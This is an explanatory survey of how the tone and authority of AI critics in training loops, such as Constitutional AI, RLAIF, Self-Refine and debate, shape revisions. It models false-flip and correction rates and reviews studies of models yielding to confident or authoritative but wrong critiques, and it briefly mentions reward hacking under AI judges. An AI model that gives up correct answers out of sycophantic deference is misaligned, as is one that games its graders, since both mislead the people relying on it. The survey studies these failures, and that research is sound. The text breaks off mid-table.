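# How the tone and authority of AI critiques affect what models learn from them

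## How critique loops train a model, and where tone enters

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights in two phases. Pretraining sets them using an enormous body of text, and further training adjusts them with chosen examples or rewards until the model behaves like a useful assistant. People once supplied nearly all the material for the second phase by writing sample answers and picking the better of two answers. Since about 2022, AI models have supplied a growing share of it, mostly because they are faster and cheaper.

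In a critique loop, one model, the critic, comments on an answer. The reviser, often the same model with a different prompt, gets the comment and either rewrites the answer or leaves it unchanged. Developers can then train a model on the result.

Every critique has content, which is the fault it points out, and a manner of expressing it. "Could step three be off?" and "Step three is wrong. Fix it." point to the same line of a proof. Whether that difference can change a trained model depends first on which text the training process uses. A critique can reach the model as context (text it reads before answering), as a training target (text it practises producing), only through the revised answer, or only as a score. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, similarly sort training methods by how much of the critic's language they keep, from methods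 that show the model the whole critique during training to methods that reduce a judgment about two answers to a single number.

### Constitutional AI: criticise, rewrite, fine-tune

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without collecting human labels for harm. They wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution, and had a model apply it to its own answers. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward. That training had covered only helpfulness, so the model would help with almost any request.

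The researchers give this model a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. They append a critique request, and the model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then append a revision request, and the model writes a new answer that advises against it. Finally, they pair the original prompt with the revised answer and discard the first answer and the critique.

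"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, with one of sixteen principles drawn at random each round. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. The critique is therefore part of the reviser's context, and it reaches the model in training only through the revised answer.

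The first of the sixteen critique requests begins "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful" and then asks about ways it is unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. This wording presupposes a fault. About half of the requests instead ask whether there was a problem, though four of those also ask for the strongest argument against the answer or for ways to improve it. A revision request follows every critique, whether or not the critique identified a problem.

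It was reasonable to presume that the first answers to these prompts were flawed, since they were typically quite harmful. The same presumption would usually be wrong for arithmetic that a model mostly gets right. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a critic prompt designed for that case. The critic has a strict and skeptical persona, but its instructions forbid it to assume either that the answer is right or that it is wrong. It may flag an error only if it can name a specific mistake, and otherwise it must report that it found none.

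Bai and colleagues read samples of the Constitutional AI critiques from their largest model and found some reasonable and many inaccurate or overstated. One sample in their appendix starts from a question about shoplifting. The first revision refuses and suggests food banks. The second critique calls that answer perfect. The third faults it for not mentioning that theft is illegal, even though it already did, and the reviser strengthens the warning. The fourth, apparently written with young children in mind, objects to the mention of illegality, and the reviser removes it. These changes did no harm, but the reviser altered the answer after each complaint, including one that was false.

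The team also tried requesting a revision directly, without a critique. Skipping the critique made small models less harmless but made no noticeable difference for large ones. In large models, the improvement therefore probably came mostly from the revision request and little from the content of the critique. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, a plain-language summary from April 2023, adds that the company uses a different set of principles for its own model, Claude.

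### Grading instead of rewriting: the preference stage and RLAIF

The second stage of Constitutional AI compares answers instead of rewriting them. The fine-tuned model produces two answers to the same harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, one principle, and the answers as options A and B, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each letter. They use these probabilities as labels, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, to train a preference model that can score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant toward answers that score well.

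In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI grader's preferences supply the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes it as replacing a human's probability of preferring one answer over another with an AI's. A 2025 textbook with the same main title treats Constitutional AI as one version of a broader practice, which has since spread to grading against written rubrics in areas where answers can't be checked automatically.

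In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested replacing human preference labels with AI ones. They gave a grader model instructions, a text and two candidate responses, then converted its probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" into a preference. Because graders tend to favour a response for its position, the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. In some runs the grader first wrote a rationale. A reward model trained on these preferences then scored the learner's answers. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for training on human feedback, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

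They also tried direct RLAIF, a shortcut that drops the reward model. The grader rates each answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the grader assigns to each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

In all these variants the critique reaches the learner only as a score, so the learner never reads the grader's rationale, whatever its tone. But the way the grader writes can still affect the score. When Bai and colleagues had their feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing, the reasoning usually committed to one option, which drove the probabilities to nearly 0 or 1. Training on these overconfident labels pushed the assistant toward more extreme responses. The researchers got better behaviour by restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

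### Self-Refine: revision without training

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest form of the loop. A model writes an answer, then uses a second prompt to write feedback on it. The feedback should be specific (it picks out a phrase or a line) and actionable (it proposes a change). The model then uses a third prompt to rewrite the answer, with the feedback and all earlier drafts in view. The cycle repeats up to four times or until the feedback indicates that nothing needs fixing. The critique is only part of the model's context, so it doesn't change the weights and doesn't persist after the conversation ends.

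Across seven tasks, the method raised scores by about 20 points on average. The content of the feedback mattered a good deal. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback, and 0 with no feedback. Maths scores rose by 0.2 points or less, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths was that "everything looks good". When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain rose above 5 points.

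Later results are less encouraging for models that revise their answers without guidance. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *RefineBench* that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 points over repeated rounds of improving its own answers, while DeepSeek-R1's score fell slightly. With targeted outside feedback, strong models reached near-perfect scores within five turns.

Self-Refine becomes a training method when developers save its transcripts and train a model on them. If they keep only the prompt and the final draft, as in Constitutional AI, the critique affects the model only through the revised answer. If they train the model to write the whole sequence of draft, feedback and new draft, the critique is itself a training target. They can also put the draft and critique in the prompt and train only on the rewrite, which makes the critique context during training. *Critique-RL* (2025) fine-tuned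 on Self-Refine data sampled from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to compare Self-Refine with the paper's own method.

*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) describes the common method, in which developers collect pairs of "bad" and "good" answers and train a model to turn the bad answer into the good one. A stronger model often writes the good answers. This method has two known weaknesses. The mistakes in the data may differ from those the model makes in use, and the model may learn one narrow pattern of correction that fails on other tasks.

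### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a contest for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The contest is zero-sum, and the models train by self-play, meaning against copies of themselves.

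In the debate proposal's example, two debaters argue over where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge doesn't need a list of every consideration, because each debater has a reason to raise the objection that would defeat the other's answer. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate. To save human time, the proposal also allows for a model that learns to predict the judge's verdicts and replaces the judge most of the time.

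In debate, unlike the other procedures, the critic is also the learner. Each debater receives its rival's criticism as context, and training strengthens or weakens the debater's own criticism according to the judge's verdict, which arrives as a score. The method depends on the hypothesis that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. If it holds, Irving and colleagues hope, both debaters will settle into telling the truth "in the most convincing manner possible". The judge therefore rewards manner as well as truth, and a judge that favours assured wording would train debaters to sound assured. The paper's one experiment cannot test this, because the debaters revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, and pixels have no tone. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels.

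### Tone, authority cues and deference

Tone is the way a critique is worded, such as confidently or tentatively, sternly or politely, apart from the fault it names. An authority cue is anything that marks the critic's standing, such as the label "expert", "mentor" or "peer", or phrasing the critique as a command. The two overlap because a curt order has a tone and also implies that the critic has the right to give orders.

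To study either, an experimenter has to keep the content constant. *RAudit* (2026) keeps the text of a critique the same and changes the preamble, which is either polite and collaborative or stern and imperative. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses two separate instructions for each debate speech. A content plan fixes the evidence, the accusation and the conclusion, and a style plan governs the wording. The style plan may not alter the degree of certainty, so the design tests manner while holding confidence constant.

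"This is certainly wrong" and "this may be wrong" differ both in tone and in the stated likelihood of a fault. If the critic is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, a sensible reviser should give more weight to the confident version. Calibration gives no similar reason to weigh a rude critique more heavily than a polite one.

Deference means changing an answer because of who criticizes it or how, whether or not the criticism is right. It overlaps with sycophancy, which means yielding to another party at the expense of accuracy, but a reviser that defers to a stern critic sometimes reaches the correct answer. Detecting deference requires comparing how the reviser responds to the same criticism delivered in two ways, because in a single revision it might have changed the answer on the merits.

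A model trained through a critique loop might pick up the critic's errors, the critic's manner, or a general tendency to change its answers when challenged. If a critic firmly but wrongly labels 91 as prime and the reviser adopts the error, the false answer enters the training data, and the model learns it without ever seeing the critique. The model can pick up the critic's manner, such as sternness or constant hedging, most directly by training on the critic's own text, though some of that manner may also carry over into the revised answers. The obvious way to teach a model to yield is to train it on challenges followed by concessions, with the challenge still in its context.

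The critique-and-revise stage of Constitutional AI, as Bai and colleagues ran it, removes the critiques before training. A critic's errors can easily reach the model through the revised responses, but the model is unlikely to learn to give in to criticism. Other methods keep the critique in the training context. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained this way may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, including wrong ones.

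Training only on corrections can teach a model to change its answers whether or not they are right. In *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on examples that each showed a question, a wrong answer and then the right one. When prompted to revise its answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the trained model fixed 98.9% of its wrong answers but also abandoned 98.7% of its right ones, and accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. Adding examples in which a correct answer stays unchanged largely fixed the problem. The experiment had no critic, so the model learned to switch answers rather than to defer to anyone, but a critique loop whose data contain only successful corrections also lacks examples of keeping a correct answer.

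### Counting what a revision gains and loses

That result makes sense only with two rates in hand. Yang and colleagues split self-correction into keeping right answers right and turning wrong answers right, and they measure each separately. A false flip is a revision that turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and its rate *p* is a share of the answers that were correct. A correction turns a wrong answer into a correct one, and its rate *r* is a share of the answers that were wrong. (Yang and colleagues report the share of right answers kept, which is 1 − *p*.) With initial accuracy *A*,

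accuracy after revision = *A*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *A*)*r*.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. With a mild critic, revision makes 10% of the right answers wrong (*p*) and corrects 40% of the wrong ones (*r*). That is 80 answers each way, so accuracy stays at 80%. A sterner critic raises *p* to 15% and *r* to 50%, so revision spoils 120 right answers and corrects 100 wrong ones. The reviser accepts more criticism and corrects more mistakes, but accuracy drops to 78%. A training set built from all the revised answers would contain 220 wrong ones, compared with 200 among the original answers.

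Revision breaks even when gains equal losses, that is when (1 − *A*)*r* = *Ap*. Dividing both sides by (1 − *A*)*p* gives

*r*/*p* = *A*/(1 − *A*).

At 80% accuracy, the correction rate has to be four times the false-flip rate. The mild critic just meets that ratio, and the stern one reaches only 3.3. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition and notes that the required ratio rises steeply, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a critic that makes more than one in nineteen correct answers wrong does net damage even if it corrects every error.

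Measured results fit this pattern. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models reconsider their answers. The table compares two of those results with two from Yang and colleagues. In all four, the models revised their answers within a conversation, and their weights did not change. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Case | Source | *A* | *p* | *r* | *r*/*p* | Break-even ratio | Accuracy after |
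|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 6.4 | 8.4 | 88.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 71.0% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 5.4 | 2.4 | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 93.6% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 7.5 | 14.6 | 92.1% |

In Zhang's data, the small Llama model changes nearly a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rises 25 points. The large model fixes errors at the same rate and spoils far fewer correct answers, but its accuracy falls because it started with many more correct answers. These rates also depend on more than the model itself. Two closely related 8B models start at 17.4% and 71.0% on the same benchmark, probably largely because the studies prompted and scored them differently.

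Instructions can raise the correction rate and the false-flip rate together, much as the stern critic does in the example. Yang and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B to look for errors in its answers. On BoolQ, this produced a correction rate of 62.3%, compared with 29.8% when the question was simply repeated, and a false-flip rate of 45.4%, compared with 14.0%. By the formula, a starting accuracy of 62.3% becomes 64.8% after the plain repeat and about 57.5% after the fault-finding prompt. A prompt stressing confidence lowered both rates. Zhang likewise found, across 11 models on BoolQ, that more forceful instructions to switch added more false flips than corrections. These prompts changed the model's task as well as the tone of the request, so they are not clean tests of tone.

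Accuracy before and after review is not enough to determine how often a reviewer fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones. Reitich cites a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. The same drop could come from a reviewer that spoiled 8 correct answers and fixed no errors, or from one that spoiled 17 and fixed all 9 errors.

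The balance between the two rates matters more when critique is repeated. If *p* and *r* stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches *r*/(*r* + *p*) regardless of where it started. In the example, this limit is 80% for the mild critic and 76.9% for the stern one. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) works out the special case with no false flips, where accuracy after *t* rounds is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*(1 − *A*) and approaches 100% for any correction rate above zero.

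## Three views of what critique style does to a model

A sterner critic can raise the false-flip rate, the correction rate or both, and training then uses the resulting revisions. There are three main views of the result. On the deference view, the critic's style teaches a model to yield. On the content view, what the model learns depends on the critic's knowledge, and the effect of tone mostly disappears. On the firmness view, an assured critic teaches the model to get more answers right. Few researchers defend any of these views in full. Most offer a finding or remark that supports one premise, and some papers contain evidence for two opposing views.

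### The deference view

1. A reviser responds to a critique's tone, and to the critic's apparent standing, as well as to its content.
2. Developers train models on the resulting revisions.
3. Nothing in the loop penalizes the reviser for yielding to a bad critique.
4. A model trained on the products of yielding learns to yield. *(Most open to doubt.)*

Conclusion: critics that sound certain or senior teach the trained model to defer.

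There is fairly strong evidence that tone and the speaker's standing affect models' answers within a conversation. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) added a note endorsing a wrong option to 300 multiple-choice questions that the open model Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven screening trials. Changing the note from "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure" to "The answer is B" raised the error rate by 16 percentage points, or by 27 points when a false argument followed. Attributing the note to the session organiser or a named professor, instead of another participant, added about 10 points without the argument and about 25 with it. When the note came just after the answer options, the error rate rose from 0.9% to 6.6% with a hedged note from a participant and to 49.9% with a blunt note from the organiser.

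Other models may react very differently. Ni cites *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026), which found that a note from a "verified source" flipped 45% of this model's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

The model also received these notes before it had answered, whereas a reviser in a critique loop can normally see its own draft. In another experiment, Ni used questions that the model gets right only some of the time. A wrong note with no argument overturned 1.9% of the model's correct answers when its earlier reasoning and answer were in view, and 27.6% when they were not. With a false argument attached, the figures were 20.5% and 40.2%. That experiment did not vary tone, but it suggests that bluntness alone may sway a reviser less than it sways a model with no draft in view.

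The evidence on standing is more mixed. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 21 ways of wording a user's claim on 14 models and about 42,000 factual questions. Stated confidence and the claim's source both made a large difference. A wrong claim that the user credited to "an expert in this area" cut accuracy by 16 points. But when users called themselves experts, said they would evaluate the response, or begged the model not to let them down, each framing changed accuracy by at most two points compared with its alternatives. Among outside sources, another AI influenced the models least, which is relevant because the critic in a training loop is usually another AI.

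The premises about training data and missing penalties hold for only some loops. Bai and colleagues describe no step in Constitutional AI for removing revisions that responded to a false criticism. By contrast, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critic only if it names a real weakness, the model follows the advice, and the answer improves on that point. The successful revisions then become training data.

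The claim that training on revisions that yield to criticism produces a model that yields is harder to defend, at least where developers drop the critique before training. It is stronger when the critique stays in the model's context. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *ReCrit* that a model trained only on opposing feedback could learn that criticism means "change the answer". Their most strongly fine-tuned model lost more right answers under criticism than it gained by fixing wrong ones. That result concerns trained weights, but it does not isolate the effect of tone.

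A model can also become deferential without any critic in its training. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that make a model switch to a wrong answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". They found that these heads already exist after pretraining. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such a cue, was enough to make it follow cues in chat format at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. If so little generic training can make a model defer, then deference after a critique loop is poor evidence that the model learned it from the critics' style.

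### The content view

1. A critique improves a revision mainly through what the critic knows about the fault.
2. Checks on outcomes discard the revisions that a persuasive but wrong critique has spoiled. *(Most open to doubt.)*
3. Many pipelines drop the critique before training, so the model never reads its tone.

Conclusion: most of the effect of tone disappears before it can reach the weights.

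Ni's experiments also support the premise about knowledge. When the model had its own wrong answer in view, a bare note naming the right option corrected 23.3% of cases, while the same note with a sound explanation corrected 71.4%. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in trained weights, where withholding task information from the critic did more harm than simplifying its instructions. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) studied translations revised within a conversation and found that tone had weak and noisy effects, while the amount of detail mattered more. But shorter feedback produced better translations, so the study is better evidence that tone matters little than that richer content helps.

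Constitutional AI only partly supports this view. It reports that large models revised about as well without a critique, which fits the claim that tone makes little difference in the end, but not the claim that the critic's knowledge produced the gains.

When an outcome check works, the training sets produced with a mild critic and a stern critic can differ only slightly. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 800 correct first answers, a perfect check would remove every wrong revision, including the 120 answers that the stern critic spoiled. The mild critic would then leave 800 training answers, of which 80 (10%) are corrections, and the stern critic would leave 780, of which 100 (13%) are corrections.

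Harmlessness, essays and advice have no perfect check like those for school mathematics. Another model usually judges them, and its judgment may itself depend on tone. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) includes a prompt for choosing the better of two critiques of a summary. One of its six criteria is tone, which should be respectful and professional without being harsh, so a pipeline built on such choices deliberately selects for tone.

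*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a rubric finds the critique relevant and useful. The rubric is there because a model may reach the right answer despite a vague or irrelevant critique. But it should also remove cases in which the reviser received a misleading critique and rightly ignored it. If developers put the surviving critiques in the model's context, the model trains almost entirely on critiques worth following and sees few examples of rejecting a bad one, even though every answer in the data is correct.

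Outcome rewards also do not necessarily produce a more knowledgeable critic. In preliminary experiments, *Critique-RL* rewarded critics according to whether the revision was correct, but the critics did not become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### The firmness view

1. A tentative critic leaves errors standing or repeats a user's mistake.
2. A firm critic gives the model grounds to overrule a user who is pressing for a wrong answer.
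3. Trusting a reliable critic is reasonable.
4. A critic's firmness is a sign of its reliability. *(Most open to doubt.)*

Conclusion: training on revisions that follow firm critiques teaches a model to get more answers right and to keep them under pressure.

Seo and colleagues found some support for the premise about tentative critics. Of the wordings they tested, "I am not very sure that the answer is X" influenced the models least, whether X was right or wrong. A hesitant critic may therefore fail to persuade a model even when its point is valid.

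The premise about overruling a user comes from *RAudit*. On arithmetic problems where a user had suggested a wrong answer, a firm auditor restored more accuracy within the conversation than a polite one did. The paper attributes this to authority giving the model "permission" to override the hint. But in the published examples, the polite auditor also repeats the user's wrong number, so the difference in content may account for much of the gap. The same paper supports the deference view on causal questions, where adding a stern preamble to the same critique produced more additional false flips than corrections.

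Polite wording can also put pressure on a model. The strongest wording that Seo and colleagues tested was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut accuracy by 29 points, nearly twice the effect of citing an expert. One of the polite auditors in *RAudit* likewise suggests that "we" may have missed a fee. Collaborative critics are not necessarily weak, so a study that contrasts firm and polite critics may be comparing two kinds of pressure.

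It is reasonable for a model to trust a reliable critic, but how reliable the critic must be depends on the model's own competence. If a critic's proposed answers are right 80% of the time, adopting them all helps a model that is right 50% of the time but hurts one that is right 95% of the time. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated this threshold for nine models and found that it rises with competence. Where a model had only a 10% chance of answering correctly alone, eight of the nine gained even from a source that was always wrong, provided that its errors were near misses. At higher levels of competence, five of the models lost accuracy by consulting a source whose errors were near misses, however reliable it was. No rule based on the source alone was best for any of the nine models, and yielding to firm critics is a rule of that kind.

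Firmness is an even weaker sign of reliability. A person who speaks firmly may have checked the facts, but a critic in a training loop is often firm because a developer prompted it to be, and then it is equally firm when it is wrong. Authority labels can be unreliable in the same way. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment in which four small open models answered questions, read the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. Some peers carried labels such as "team leader". As the number of labelled peers grew, the models moved toward the answer those peers endorsed, whether it was right or wrong. When the peers were split, adding a single label raised the false-flip rate from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the correction rate from 32.7% to 30.4%. The models had no way to tell that the labels were uninformative, and a model usually has no way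 to tell this about a critic's stern preamble either.

### The questions that divide the views

1. **Does tone move revisions when the content stays the same?** The deference and firmness views both need it to, and they disagree about whether false flips or corrections grow more. The content view needs the effect to be small. It is hard to run a clean test because harsher wording tends to change the substance. When Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite feedback in a negative tone, only 7 of 12 sampled rewrites passed a strict check that the substance had survived, often because a minor fault had come to sound serious.

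2. **Does a model's trust track the critic's reliability?** If models yield more to critics that are usually right, and less on questions they already answer well, a strong response to firmness could be sensible. If they respond equally to firm critics that are right and firm critics that are wrong, it is deference.

3. **Do AI graders reward confident wording?** Where no answer key exists, the content view relies on graders to catch bad revisions, and a grader that prefers assured prose would let some through. The reward can also depend on persuasion directly. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic earned its reward by convincing an AI judge of the correct verdict on another model's solution. It improved only slowly, and the paper did not analyse in detail what the critic wrote. Whether such a critic would learn to sound surer remains open.

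4. **Does the effect reach the weights?** Most of the results on tone and authority concern a single conversation. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, with critics that differ only in tone, and then give both copies identical new critiques. If the deference view is right, the copy trained with the stern critic should have the higher false-flip rate. On the content view the two should barely differ, and on the firmness view the stern critic's copy should correct more errors without abandoning more right answers.

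5. **Can training remove it?** Rewarding correct answers may not be enough. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning that included rewards for checkably correct answers, and the effect of misleading cues grew in 12 of 13 comparisons. Xu and colleagues instead mix opposing, neutral and supportive feedback so that tone becomes an unreliable guide, and they penalize the loss of a correct answer separately. Any such method also has to leave the model willing to accept a critique that is right.

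## Same criticism, different tone: what happens to the revision

Researchers can test whether tone alone changes a revision by giving a model the same criticism in two different tones and comparing the results. The closest experiments all measure behaviour within a conversation, without changing the model's weights.

### A stern preamble on causal questions

*RAudit* contains the most direct comparison. Each question is a short story followed by a claim about cause and effect. The story contains a trap, such as a hidden common cause that makes two things rise and fall together. A model judges the claim, an auditor (the critic) comments on the reasoning without knowing the right answer, and the model answers again. The comparison varies only the critique's preamble, from polite to stern.

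Five models each revised 226 answers under each preamble. Of the 1,130 first answers, 518 were right and 612 were wrong. With the polite preamble, the models changed 100 right answers to wrong ones (a false-flip rate of 19.3%) and corrected 154 wrong ones (a correction rate of 25.2%). With the stern preamble, they changed 149 right answers to wrong ones (28.8%) and corrected 188 wrong ones (30.7%). Revision improved accuracy in both conditions, but the models ended with 15 fewer right answers under the stern preamble than under the polite one.

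The rise in false flips is better established than the net loss. A rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent puts the rise at more than three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The same calculation gives the net difference a standard error of about 24 answers, so the loss of 15 could easily be noise. The stern tone made the models switch answers more often but didn't help them choose which ones to switch. Right answers moved more than wrong ones, the opposite of what should happen if a stern auditor simply made a model check its work more carefully.

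The net effect also looks small because only 46% of the first answers were right. If 80% had been right and the two rates had stayed the same, accuracy would fall to 69.6% after the polite audit and to 63.1% after the stern one, although a model that accurate might well have different rates.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the change from the polite to the stern preamble, with the rates in percentage points.

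| Model | False-flip rate | Correction rate | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +14.8 | 0.0 | −16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +12.5 | +6.1 | −7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +14.1 | +11.2 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +8.2 | +9.2 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 accounts for the whole net loss, since the other four models together had a net gain of one answer. (An appendix gives GPT-3.5's net change as −15, but the rows add up to the published total only with the −16 in the main text.) GPT-3.5 is also the oldest of the five models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier and are several generations behind current models.

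The grading is another weak point. GPT-4o judged whether each answer in the tone comparison was right. In a separate check, *RAudit* had GPT-5.2 regrade a set of responses that GPT-4o had graded. Claude's false-flip rate rose from 17.1% to 33.3%, while Llama's fell from 23.4% to 12.7%. Both shifts are larger than the average effect of tone, so a different judge might have changed the results of the tone comparison.

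The stern auditor's tone also did not reflect its accuracy. When it named a particular trap, it was right 86% of the time for confounding (a hidden common cause), but only 33% for selection bias and 14.5% for feedback loops, so a model that took firmness as a sign of a correct diagnosis would often have been wrong.

### Why the firm auditor did better on arithmetic

In the arithmetic experiment, six models each answered 500 GSM8K problems with a user's confident but wrong hint in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99.4% without the hints and 95.4% with them. After a polite audit it scored 94.4%, and after a firm one 98.0%. The gap between audits was much smaller for GPT-3.5, which scored 88.8% after the polite one and 89.4% after the firm one.

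*RAudit* argues that a firm tone helps because it gives a model permission to overrule a bad hint. But on more ambiguous causal questions, the paper says, the model takes a stern tone as evidence that it has made a mistake.

Nearly all the difference between the firm and polite audits was in false flips. Over about 3,000 revisions each, there were 32 false flips after a firm audit and 88 after a polite one, while the numbers of corrections were similar, at 46 and 49. This counts against the permission account, which predicts that the firm audit would mainly correct answers that had given in to the hint. In the false flips, the model had already answered correctly despite the hint, so it needed no permission to overrule the hint.

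The published transcripts point instead to the difference in content noted earlier. In one, a model correctly works out that 12 fruits are left. The polite auditor mentions the user's hint of 17 and asks whether there are hidden fruits, and the model invents five more. Another polite audit calls the user's wrong number "the expected answer in the system", which is a gently worded appeal to authority. The firm auditor tends to point out where the model's conclusion conflicts with its own calculation. In one case it notes that the model's figures add up to 3,140 and asks why the answer is 3,771. In another it tells the model to check its answer again without giving priority to outside hints.

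These transcripts are illustrations chosen for the paper, so other polite audits may not have mentioned the hint. Still, in a fair comparison, either both auditors or neither would mention it.

The size of the effect is also unclear. The accuracy figures imply that firm auditing added about 124 right answers across the six models, but the counts of changed answers show a net gain of 14. Both sets of figures favour the firm auditor over the polite one, but they offer little support for the view that firmness itself helps, because the audits also differ so much in content.

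### Warm, neutral and harsh feedback on translations

Liu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, in which seven open models translated sentences from British and German parliamentary records. An evaluator model scored each translation out of 100 and could add comments. Another model reworded this feedback in a positive, neutral or negative tone, with instructions to keep the score, the main issue and the recommendation. The original translator then revised its work, and the automatic metric xCOMET estimated the quality of the revision, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

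| Condition | Mean xCOMET score |
|---|---|
| Original translation, no revision | 83.46 |
| Raw feedback | 82.13 |
| Neutral rewrite | 83.50 |
| Positive rewrite | 81.78 |
| Negative rewrite | 81.69 |
| Brief rewrite | 83.30 |
| Detailed rewrite | 80.67 |

Neutral rewrites scored 1.37 points above raw feedback, while positive ones scored 0.35 below it and negative ones 0.45 below. Raw feedback was scored on a larger set of translations, so comparing the rewrites with one another is safer. Positive and negative rewrites scored about the same, 1.72 and 1.82 points below neutral ones. This is hard to reconcile with either the deference view or the firmness view, since both imply that gentle and stern critics have different effects.

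The amount of detail made a bigger difference. Brief feedback beat detailed feedback by 2.63 points on average and did better in all 42 combinations of translator and translation direction. But even the best condition left the translations about as good as they were before revision.

Parts of the design may have kept the effect of tone small. The reviser saw the numerical score in every version, and a score of 95 out of 100 indicates a minor fault however sharply the comment describes it. Every prompt also called the critic a "mentor", whatever the tone, and explicitly allowed the reviser to leave the text unchanged.

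Some of the harsh rewrites also made minor faults sound serious. For example, the rewriting model turned a comment that gave a German–English translation 95 out of 100, with a small stylistic reservation, into a broadly unfavourable judgement. Some of the loss after harsh feedback may therefore come from a change in substance rather than in tone.

The tone results also come from only one metric, xCOMET. Structured feedback, which uses labelled fields, scored 1.56 points above raw feedback on xCOMET, but the two scored almost the same on a second metric, which was used on a smaller sample. The advantage of neutral wording might also shrink on another metric.

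### Casual pushback and formal critique

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that an offhand remark could be far more persuasive to models than a formal critique. If models simply deferred to authority, the formal critique should sway them more.

Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and each answer was then challenged with a different one from another model. The first answer was right in about half of the cases, and whenever it was wrong, the challenge contained the right answer. In the formal challenges, the model was told to assess a piece of reasoning and consider its own earlier analysis. The casual challenges resembled a user's remarks. In another condition, the model judged the two answers side by side.

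The table averages the results over the eight models. Its last column gives the break-even accuracy, *r*/(*r* + *p*), above which a challenge does net harm.

| Challenge | False-flip rate *p* | Correction rate *r* | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 66% |
| Formal, with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 59% |
| Casual: "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 60% |
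| Casual: "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% |
| Both answers side by side, model as judge | 31.1% | 55.7% | 64% |

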